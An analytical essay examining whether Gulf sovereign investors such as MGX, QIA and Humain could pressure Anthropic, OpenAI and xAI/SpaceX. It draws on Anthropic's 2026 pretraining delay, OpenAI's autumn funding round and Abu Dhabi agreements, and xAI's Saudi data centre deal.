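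Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers and users intend. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

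Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei would postpone the training run again if necessary. Anthropic also said it would try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier company.

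Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and related work. It had already moved dozens of others to such work in recent months.

### How much the delay achieves

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

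The two assessments are compatible because they address different questions. Amodei was talking about competition, where a company with a three-month lead loses half of it by waiting six weeks. The forecasters were asking when dangerous AI will arrive, and a late pretraining run makes little difference to that date if research continues. Anthropic's researchers still have their existing models and most of their computing power.

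A waiting period has a larger effect in the same modelling because it applies to each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland wrote that if Anthropic's 14-day version stayed in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for it. They explained that the delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

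All these numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how far AI can accelerate its own development. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of new capabilities by less than a month. The delay could still be worthwhile, since Amodei's stated purpose was to make the weights harder to steal and the next model better behaved, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure either benefit.

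A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pause was a real sacrifice, asking if Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal schedule could settle that. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 people off the teams that build Anthropic's models is better evidence of sincerity, because a company between training runs would not need to move them.

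Anthropic also had other reasons to look careful that month. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a few days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was sceptical of Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see.

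### What the shareholders made of it

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. At the offer price, that would add about $100 billion to the company's value and $2 billion to the value of a 2 percent stake. MGX may therefore have gained more than $1 billion on paper that morning from a decision to show restraint.

One morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved them. Buyers may also have decided that a company able to wait six weeks must be well ahead, or that such a short delay would do it little harm. Still, the rise counts against the idea that investors who want returns will always punish a delay. If they sometimes reward one, a state fund that cares only about money has no reason to object.

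### Acting alone

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had given investors a different impression in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the document as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as treating pacing as something the whole industry must do together, except for admitting outside evaluators, which Anthropic would do alone. He also found a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to use its own models to build better ones, a process that Amodei now wants to slow down by law.

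There is no outright contradiction. A prospectus is partly a legal defence, and lawyers discourage companies from promising sacrifices that might hurt the share price. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, states that the company remains free to pause development. A six-week delay is also far less than what Amodei has in mind for the industry. He still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

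That reason makes rivalry between states part of a decision that looks purely corporate. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, similarly describes each company and each country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research together.

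Amodei had faced a similar choice in July 2025, when he wanted every AI company to refuse Gulf money, saw that the others would not, and took it. In November 2026 he again wanted a rule for every company and didn't have one. This time Anthropic partly followed the rule on its own, most likely because it could now afford to.

### The money behind the delay

Anthropic had just completed a public share offering. As late as 17 November it planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold more shares at a higher price. The banks then took up an option on another 147 million, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Of that, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies, none of them from the Gulf, bought non-voting shares in the $26 billion private sale. Zinner reported that Anthropic expected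 to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of the shares with financing they had already promised, so not all of that money was new. Anthropic already had large funds before the offering, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion in October. That would give it close to $250 billion after the sale.

Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, an average of about $8 billion every six weeks. At worst, if all of the capacity sat idle during the six-week delay, Anthropic would have wasted 7 percent of what it had just raised. In practice it can use the machines to serve customers or run experiments, so the cost is probably far lower.

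The delay is therefore a poor test of whether investors can prevent restraint. Anthropic did not need MGX's approval, votes or further investment. The announcement describes the decision only as recent, so Anthropic may have made it shortly before the listing, when weaker demand for the shares would have hurt the company, though even then it had more than $100 billion available.

A similar delay in the summer of 2025 would have been a harder test, but none is on record. Anthropic's latest funding round at that point had raised $3.5 billion, less than a thirtieth of what it kept from the listing, and Amodei was telling his staff that it would be difficult to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. QIA was about to become a significant investor. If Anthropic had wanted to delay a training run that August, its managers would have had to consider how QIA and the other prospective investors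 would react.

Anthropic's suppliers now have more to bargain with than its Gulf shareholders do. Google may still provide another $10 billion, subject to conditions, and Amazon had $15 billion left in a funding facility at the end of July. Contracts also specify what happens if Anthropic falls behind on rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used such rights to pressure the company. Amazon's money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so postponing a training run would not cut it off. AMD's terms are a little tighter because its payments depend on Anthropic's chips being in use as well as delivered.

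## OpenAI and its investors from Abu Dhabi

In autumn 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise about a sixth of what Anthropic kept from its listing, and by early December it had secured only part of that. The largest expected backer was a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates that included MGX. Anthropic had more money than it could soon spend when it announced its delay in November, so OpenAI had more reason than Anthropic to care what an investor wanted.

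### MGX's purchases since 2024

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, about seven months after MGX was founded, in a round led by the New York venture firm Thrive Capital. A year later, it was among the investors who bought shares from OpenAI's current and former employees, a sale that raised no money for OpenAI. MGX took part in two more OpenAI funding rounds in 2026.

| Date | What investors bought | Valuation | MGX's part |
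|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion of new securities | $157 billion | One of several investors |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion of employees' shares | $500 billion | One of several buyers |
| March 2026 | $122 billion of new shares, some of them conditional | $852 billion | One of the co-leads |
| Autumn 2026 | At least $11 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Member of the UAE group |

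The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) also lists a $40 billion round in March 2025, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI's valuation has risen eightfold since MGX's first purchase. The investment has gained less because OpenAI has since issued many new shares, but MGX has probably still made several times its money.

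MGX was less important to the March 2026 round than it appears. OpenAI announced the first $110 billion in February in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), with $50 billion to come from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. MGX joined afterwards as one of five firms leading a further portion of about $10 billion, alongside Andreessen Horowitz, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026).

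The final total of $122 billion leaves about $12 billion for investors other than the three technology companies. If the five firms had supplied all of that in equal parts, each would have paid $2.4 billion for less than 0.3 percent of OpenAI. MGX may well have paid less, because CFOtech UK's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026) lists many other investors, including BlackRock, Blackstone and Fidelity.

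Amazon's investment in OpenAI has a more striking term than any known in MGX's. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, identified the milestone as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in all areas. OpenAI also agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's own chips. Amazon, a commercial investor with no government behind it, therefore tied its investment to a purchase and gave OpenAI a reason to reach a capability sooner.

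### What the investors can and cannot control

No investor can appoint a director of OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation gained the power to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Even Microsoft, which then held about 27 percent, got no right to a board seat. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted, directors must disregard shareholders' profits when they decide safety and security questions.

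On paper, that is stricter than Anthropic's arrangement, under which directors balance profit against the company's purpose. But a director could still bring finances into the decision by arguing that a company without money can't serve its mission.

The investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round, including MGX, had already influenced the company without having votes. OpenAI had until then capped outside investors' profits. According to reports at the time, the 2024 investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a conventional for-profit structure within two years. SoftBank's 2025 commitment would also have shrunk if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

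These terms are the best evidence that investors' money has affected how OpenAI is governed. They are weak evidence of Abu Dhabi's influence in particular, because any investor would like to have a profit cap removed, and MGX was one of many who benefited. The investors also got less than their position might have allowed, since the non-profit kept control of the board after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

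It is unclear whether MGX receives technical information from OpenAI. In a sworn statement in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had warned investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. MGX also owns shares in Anthropic and xAI. If those stakes are passive, the rule as Altman described it would let MGX keep whatever access it has.

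### The autumn round

OpenAI began seeking up to $30 billion in September 2026. Two investors told Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, that the company had at first wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while other reports put the figure at $1.4 trillion. By early October, OpenAI was in talks with MGX and BlackRock at a price that Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, said the company had set itself. Companies can set their own price when investors are competing for shares, but investors weren't competing for shares in this round.

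On 22 October, news came out that OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that some investors had objected to the higher price. Investors from the UAE were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm that already owned OpenAI shares. OpenAI called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing and asked investors to sign by the end of the following week.

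OpenAI had not raised $30 billion by the deadline. On 31 October, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that OpenAI was now aiming for about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. In *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026), EconoTimes expected the UAE investors to anchor the round and said OpenAI might approach wealthy individuals for some of the rest.

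About $11 billion reached OpenAI on 6 November. That day, the Chinese technology news service 钛媒体 relayed a report, in *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, that a UAE investor group had promised billions of dollars and would be the largest investor in OpenAI's new funding round. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions, far less than the $30 billion SoftBank had agreed to invest months earlier.

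It is unclear whether MGX's money was part of the $11 billion. 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, names Coatue and T. Rowe Price as investors in the first payment and mentions MGX only as an investor in the round as a whole. The investors who spoke to Reuters said SoftBank and MGX had participated in the funding. The timing matters because an investor cannot threaten to withhold money it has already paid. If most of MGX's billions were due later, OpenAI still had a reason to keep MGX happy in November.

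It is also unclear how much has come in since. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report of 12 November that the total had reached $15 billion. But Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) cited a Financial Times report of 1 December that the total was about $11 billion and that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Either way, OpenAI had probably not completed a second close, the point at which the remaining investors sign and pay.

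One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients were interested, and mentioned "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. In this case OpenAI was pressing its shareholders, whereas critics of Gulf money usually worry about shareholders pressing the company. But a company that has to press its shareholders for money is not in a strong position to refuse their requests later.

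Commercial motives can explain why the UAE group stayed when others pulled back, although a state that wants an AI industry might also accept a price that other investors reject. Coatue and T. Rowe Price, which invest for clients who want returns, bought in the same round. The UAE group promised much more than they did, but MGX exists to invest in AI and had closed a $49 billion fund a few months earlier, so it had both the money and a commercial reason to spend it.

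### The agreements of 2 November

On Monday 2 November, Altman was in Abu Dhabi for the opening of ADIPEC, an energy conference. The emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, met him and then watched OpenAI sign four agreements. The fullest account is a report by the state news agency WAM, which Gulf News published as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*.

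The energy agreement is with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, on computers inside the UAE. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* that the agreement lasts several years and makes ADNOC the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier, a product for running AI agents inside businesses.

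The Abu Dhabi government signed the second agreement. It is turning some of its policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The first pilot, on food imports, was already running. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026).

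Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund that co-founded MGX, agreed with OpenAI and Inception42 to use AI to find investments and assess their risks. Under the last agreement, which runs for five years, Inception42 and OpenAI will bring OpenAI's models to government bodies, businesses and schools in the UAE and build products for large organisations there. OpenAI contributes models and engineers, and Inception42 its own AI products and consultants.

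The published accounts give no prices, so outsiders can't tell whether the contracts are worth millions or billions to OpenAI. They do show that G42's subsidiary is a party to three of the four agreements. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, the investor in OpenAI. He therefore has an interest in OpenAI's share price and also in a steady supply of its models, which a company he chairs will build into products it sells.

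A delay in training a new model would probably not break any of these agreements, since the existing models would keep working. OpenAI would find it harder to limit what a customer does with its models. Researchers and journalists have linked G42 to surveillance of dissidents using other software, though the published descriptions of the agreements don't mention such a use. If an Abu Dhabi agency wanted to use OpenAI's models this way and OpenAI refused, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it would risk losing both an important customer and its largest new investor, which answer to the same rulers. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer but not its investor.

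The government also depends on OpenAI. It checks food imports with OpenAI's models, and its oil company and sovereign fund plan to use them too, so a dispute with OpenAI would be awkward. It should become more awkward as the pilots turn into routine use.

### Whether the money depended on the agreements

Altman signed the agreements three days after OpenAI's deadline for investors and four days before the $11 billion arrived, which raises the suspicion that the agreements and the investment were linked. WAM's text does not mention an investment in OpenAI, but a government press release would be unlikely to disclose one made in exchange for a contract. Altman's visit also has an innocent explanation, because the date of the conference was unrelated to OpenAI's fundraising.

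The Hong Kong financial news service now財經 linked the two matters in its report *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者*. The report describes Altman and senior Emirati officials announcing a plan to change the energy industry with OpenAI's technology, meant to attract large Emirati investments in AI. This suggests that the talks overlapped, or at least that journalists thought they did, but it doesn't establish that the UAE group would not have invested if ADNOC had signed with another supplier.

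Dina relayed a CNBC report, based on a single source, that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE alongside the investment. OpenAI already has a part in the Stargate UAE data centre project there. If the report is right, OpenAI was seeking both money and computing capacity from the same country in the same weeks. Even without a written condition linking the two, each side would have known that a dispute over one could harm the other.

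Commercial investors make similar arrangements. Amazon's investment, for example, came with a commitment to use its chips. The UAE's case differs because its government can also offer permits, public contracts and influence in Washington. Combining money with computing capacity is therefore consistent with both seeking a profit and a policy of building an AI industry in the UAE. Only the terms could show that the policy mattered, for instance if the UAE group had paid more per share than Coatue in exchange for a larger data centre, but the reported valuation is the same for all investors.

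### A large part of the round, a small part of the company

An investment can be important to a fundraising round and still buy only a small share of the company. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, so investors who put in $20 billion would own about 1.6 percent of the company (20/1,270). The $11 billion buys about 0.9 percent.

The reports say only that the UAE group promised billions of dollars. If it promised $5 billion, it would have bought about 0.4 percent of OpenAI and supplied a quarter of the full $20 billion. If all of its money came in the first payment, it would have supplied nearly half of that payment. Any influence it had would come from these larger shares of the funding.

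OpenAI needs far more cash than this. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, this is $10 billion a month, so the $20 billion would last two months. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report that put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion, and gives its annualised revenue at the end of September as $50 billion, or about $4 billion a month.

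Investors had pledged OpenAI $122 billion in March, and $87 billion of it did not depend on a stock market listing or on artificial general intelligence. If revenue stayed at its present level and the computing bill were spread evenly over time, the $87 billion would last about 15 months, until the middle of 2027. This crude estimate excludes salaries and all other costs, and it does not account for growing revenue or for the fact that most of the computing bill probably falls in later years. Still, it suggests that the autumn round was useful but not vital, which fits OpenAI's description of it as a bridge.

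### When a threat not to invest is credible

An investor might tell OpenAI that it will stay out of the next funding round unless the company drops a planned delay. This threat has force only if OpenAI would miss the money and believes the investor would stay out after a refusal. By then, staying out can no longer change OpenAI's decision, so the investor must either be prepared to do it anyway or think it worth doing to be taken seriously next time.

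In March 2026 neither condition held for an investor like MGX. The financial investors together supplied about a tenth of the round, and others could easily have replaced MGX. By staying out, MGX would have missed a 47 percent rise in the share price by the autumn. A threat to stay out would therefore have hurt MGX far more than OpenAI.

By late October, investors' doubts that OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion had strengthened MGX's position in two ways. OpenAI had few investors who could replace a large buyer, and a large buyer gave up less by walking away. MGX could also invest elsewhere, and it bought more Anthropic shares at that company's listing a few weeks later. Its power over OpenAI therefore depended more on demand from other investors than on the size of its stake.

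When an anchor investor withdraws, the company can also lose money from other investors, who treat the decision as a sign of what a well-informed buyer thinks. If the UAE group had withdrawn in the last week of October, when some investors were already cutting their commitments, more of them might have followed. If the round had then failed, OpenAI would have had to explain the failure to the public investors it hopes to attract in 2027.

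A threat to withdraw is less believable from an investor that already owns shares, because withdrawing could lower their value. Suppose MGX already owned 1 percent of OpenAI, worth $12.5 billion. If its withdrawal forced the company to sell shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would lose $2.5 billion on paper. An investor interested only in returns would rarely risk this to stop a delay of a few weeks, unless it expected the delay to cost even more. A state might accept the loss if it cared enough about something else, such as getting an advanced model for its government or a data centre for its territory, so its threat could be believable where a pension fund's would look like a bluff. State aims could also make the threat less believable, because a state that wants computing contracts and good relations with Washington would risk those in a quarrel, as well as the value of its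 shares.

Instead of giving in to an investor's demands, OpenAI could lower its price. Raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion before the new money would mean selling just under 2 percent of the company instead of 1.6 percent. The extra shares would be worth $4 billion or $5 billion, which is roughly what it would cost existing shareholders to do without that investor, provided that the lower price brought in enough buyers. The new valuation would still be above the $852 billion of March, so those who invested then would not have lost money. Most boards would dislike the publicity, and a price cut just before a listing could hurt the listing. But $4 billion or $5 billion isn't a prohibitive price for a company of that size to pay for independence on a serious safety question.

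The calculation fails if buyers vanish at any price. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could face that in a real crash, and whoever still had cash would then be able to ask for almost anything. State funds, which have no closing date and don't have to return money to clients, are among the likeliest to still have it. (MGX's first fund does have outside clients, so it is a less pure case than Mubadala or QIA.)

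Investors can also influence a company without openly threatening it, as Amodei's worry about "soft power" implies. OpenAI's managers could abandon a delay because they expect MGX to object, even if MGX never would have.

### Delays while OpenAI was raising money

Reporters described concessions in the autumn round on its price and size, and perhaps on computing capacity. They did not describe investors bargaining over when OpenAI would train or release a model. In Abu Dhabi, Altman said that people must keep control of AI's future, a principle with "no room for debate", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026). He risked nothing by saying this in front of his investors, and the statement did not commit OpenAI to any delay or limit.

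In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, because, Altman said, it needed more safety tests. The company was raising money at the time, and Abu Dhabi's MGX had been an investor since the previous autumn. On 1 August news broke that OpenAI had raised another $8.3 billion in a round that was several times oversubscribed. OpenAI released the model four days later.

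The postponement lasted less than a month and affected a model that OpenAI planned to give away, so it hardly tested the investors' patience. They also had little power that summer, because investors wanted to buy more shares than were available. A harder test would be a long delay to a flagship model while OpenAI was still short of commitments, as it was in early December 2026.

In that situation Amazon would be a more important investor to consider than Abu Dhabi. Faisal reports that OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. If a delayed model led it to postpone the listing, it would also have to wait for $35 billion from Amazon, which is conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. That amount is more than OpenAI ever planned to raise in the entire autumn round.

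## Saudi, Qatari and Omani money in xAI

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, owns shares in Elon Musk's xAI and has agreed to develop a large data centre with it. It took on both roles in about three months. In Abu Dhabi, MGX makes the investments and G42 develops the data centres, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both companies. Humain's dual role makes xAI a good case for examining whether Gulf investment comes with conditions. But Musk controls xAI so completely that his own wishes may be enough to explain its decisions.

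### Who invested in xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023. The Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his firm, Kingdom Holding, joined a $6 billion round in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). QIA and the Oman Investment Authority (OIA), Oman's sovereign wealth fund, joined in the December round (Nagraj, 2024). China Daily (2024) also listed MGX, and put Kingdom Holding's contribution at roughly $400 million, about 7 percent of the round. How much Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi each paid is unclear.

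| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Known Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion | Prince Alwaleed, Kingdom Holding |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | $45 billion | Kingdom Holding, QIA, OIA, MGX |
| September 2025 | Over $10 billion | $200 billion | Kingdom Holding, QIA |
| Early 2026 | $20 billion | $250 billion in the merger that followed | Humain, QIA, MGX |

Bloomberg's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) attributes the September 2025 figures to one person familiar with the deal. Humain's $3 billion is the largest Gulf contribution on record. According to EnterpriseAM, it made up 15 percent of the last round, which QIA anchored.

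Some of these relationships are older than xAI. Prince Alwaleed invested $300 million in Twitter in 2011. When Musk bought the company in 2022, the prince and Kingdom Holding kept their shares, by then worth about $1.9 billion, and QIA put $375 million into the purchase. Musk later renamed Twitter X, and in March 2025 he merged it into xAI. Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026) traced the prince's money through each step. Investors who followed Musk from company to company may be investing in him more than in AI.

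### From xAI to SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, paying entirely in its own shares. The Next Web (2026) reported that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. An investor with 1 percent of xAI therefore received 0.2 percent of the combined company, which was worth five times as much as xAI. Humain described itself as a "significant minority shareholder", but if it had bought at roughly the merger price, its $3 billion was 1.2 percent of xAI and became 0.24 percent of SpaceX.

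The exchange also left the Gulf investors less exposed to setbacks at xAI, such as a delay to its main model, Grok. AI made up a fifth of the combined company's value, so a setback that cut the AI business's value by 10 percent would have cut the value of SpaceX shareholders' stakes by about 2 percent.

SpaceX also rents computing power to competitors, so it can earn money from machines it isn't using to train Grok. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes a contract in the prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. Every two and a half months, Anthropic pays SpaceX as much as Humain invested. Anthropic, which turned down Saudi money in 2024, is now a major customer of a company that Saudi Arabia partly owns.

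### What Gulf funds bought in the listing

In June 2026 SpaceX sold about 556 million shares to the public at $135 each, raising $75 billion. *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that PIF and the Kuwait Investment Authority had each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares, and that QIA was likely to order a large amount too. The funds may have received fewer shares than they ordered.

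PIF's later filings give its total holding but not its purchases. On 30 September it owned 154 million SpaceX shares worth $23.25 billion. That was 80 percent of the portfolio in the filing, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026), but the filing covers only shares listed in the United States. The stake is under 3 percent of the roughly $900 billion that PIF manages altogether.

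*Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the origin of these shares as unconfirmed. PIF reportedly owned just under 1 percent of SpaceX before the listing and owns about 1.1 percent now. SpaceX had roughly 13 billion shares before the offering, so PIF's earlier stake was at most 130 million shares. To reach its current stake, PIF would have needed at least 24 million more. These would have cost about $3.2 billion at the offer price, which is consistent with the order Bloomberg reported.

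Humain's shares could also explain the same gap, though. Humain received about 31 million shares by the estimate above, and PIF may count its subsidiary's shares as its own. In that case, PIF may have bought few or no shares in the offering. Steve Sosnick, a market strategist quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), said it was very difficult to work out from such filings which institutions held shares before the listing.

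Kingdom Holding has been more open. Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026) reports that it owns 42.4 million SpaceX shares, or 0.34 percent of the company, and that their value reached $6.83 billion on the first day of trading. PIF owns 16.87 percent of Kingdom Holding, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kingdom Holding-PIF Partnership Soars to $6.83 Billion on SpaceX Stake*, so the Saudi state indirectly owns about a sixth of this private stake.

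Hancock noted that two Abu Dhabi companies, Alpha Dhabi Holding and International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, had already invested in SpaceX in 2022, before it had an AI laboratory. According to Semafor, the current holdings of QIA, OIA and MGX are unknown because the Gulf stakes were too small for the prospectus to list.

### Musk's votes

None of these investors can outvote Musk. SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, and Musk owns most of the Class B shares. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX said he would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering. Class B holders elect a majority of the board, and Musk has enough votes overall to choose the other directors too. PIF's 1.1 percent of the shares carries only about 0.3 percent of the votes.

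American pension officials, including some at CalPERS, the fund for California's public employees, tried to change these rules before the listing. They had to rely on press reports because SpaceX had not yet published its filing. Fortune (2026) reported that the published filing contained every provision they had objected to. Musk had little reason to give way while investors were competing for shares, even if a Gulf fund had complained.

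Prince Alwaleed, PIF and QIA might still have informal influence. xAI raised money four times in less than two years, which gave it a reason to please them. But its valuation rose about tenfold in that time, so it was not desperate for money. SpaceX's listing later raised $75 billion, 25 times what Humain had invested.

### Humain as shareholder and supplier

The data centre agreement came before the investment. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Musk announced it in Washington in November 2025, at an investment forum where President Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman also spoke. It was a framework agreement, which usually leaves prices and dates to later contracts. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes further plans to build a national network of computing sites, deploy Grok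 across the country, and add Grok to Humain One, a platform that Humain sells to government and business. The data centre was to be xAI's first major computing site outside the United States.

Humain said its $3 billion investment "builds on" this partnership, which confirms that it saw the two as connected. The statement doesn't show that xAI had to accept the money to get the data centre, or had to build in Saudi Arabia to get the money. xAI had already agreed to the site when Humain invested, which makes the second condition less likely, though a private understanding could have covered both from the start.

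In July 2026, Aramco Ventures, the venture capital arm of the Saudi state oil company, led an $800 million round for Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. Together AI then agreed to use a 250-megawatt data centre with Humain, according to Middle East AI News. xAI also took Saudi capital and became a data centre tenant in Saudi Arabia, but its site deal came before the investment.

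Tenants matter to Saudi Arabia because of the size of its plans. Fortune reported that Humain wants to supply 6 percent of the world's AI computing by 2034, which would rank the kingdom third, behind the United States and China. Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad* gives the planned capacity as 6 gigawatts (6,000 megawatts) of electricity and the estimated cost as $77 billion. The site planned with xAI would provide about a twelfth of that capacity. It would also support Vision 2030, the government's programme to reduce the economy's dependence on oil, of which AI has become a "central plank", according to Fortune (2026).

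A commercial landlord would also want a tenant like xAI, but the rest of the agreement looks more like industrial policy, particularly the plan to spread one foreign company's model through a whole country. That plan might lead the Saudi government to ask for limits on Grok, since Saudi law punishes criticism of the monarchy and religion. Such limits would restrict what Grok tells Saudis but wouldn't make the model safer or slow its development.

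### What Humain has built

Humain's finished capacity is much harder to establish than its plans. In August 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected data centres in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). It is unclear whether they opened on time. By September 2026 Humain and a partner had begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, MEED reported in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October Humain was still looking for a contractor to build another 100 megawatts in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

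The status of the 500-megawatt site is also uncertain. Gizmodo still counted xAI among Humain's partners in August 2026. In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with the chipmaker Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. If that customer is xAI, it would get a tenth of the capacity Musk announced. The first chips for this capacity were due in the last quarter of the year, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

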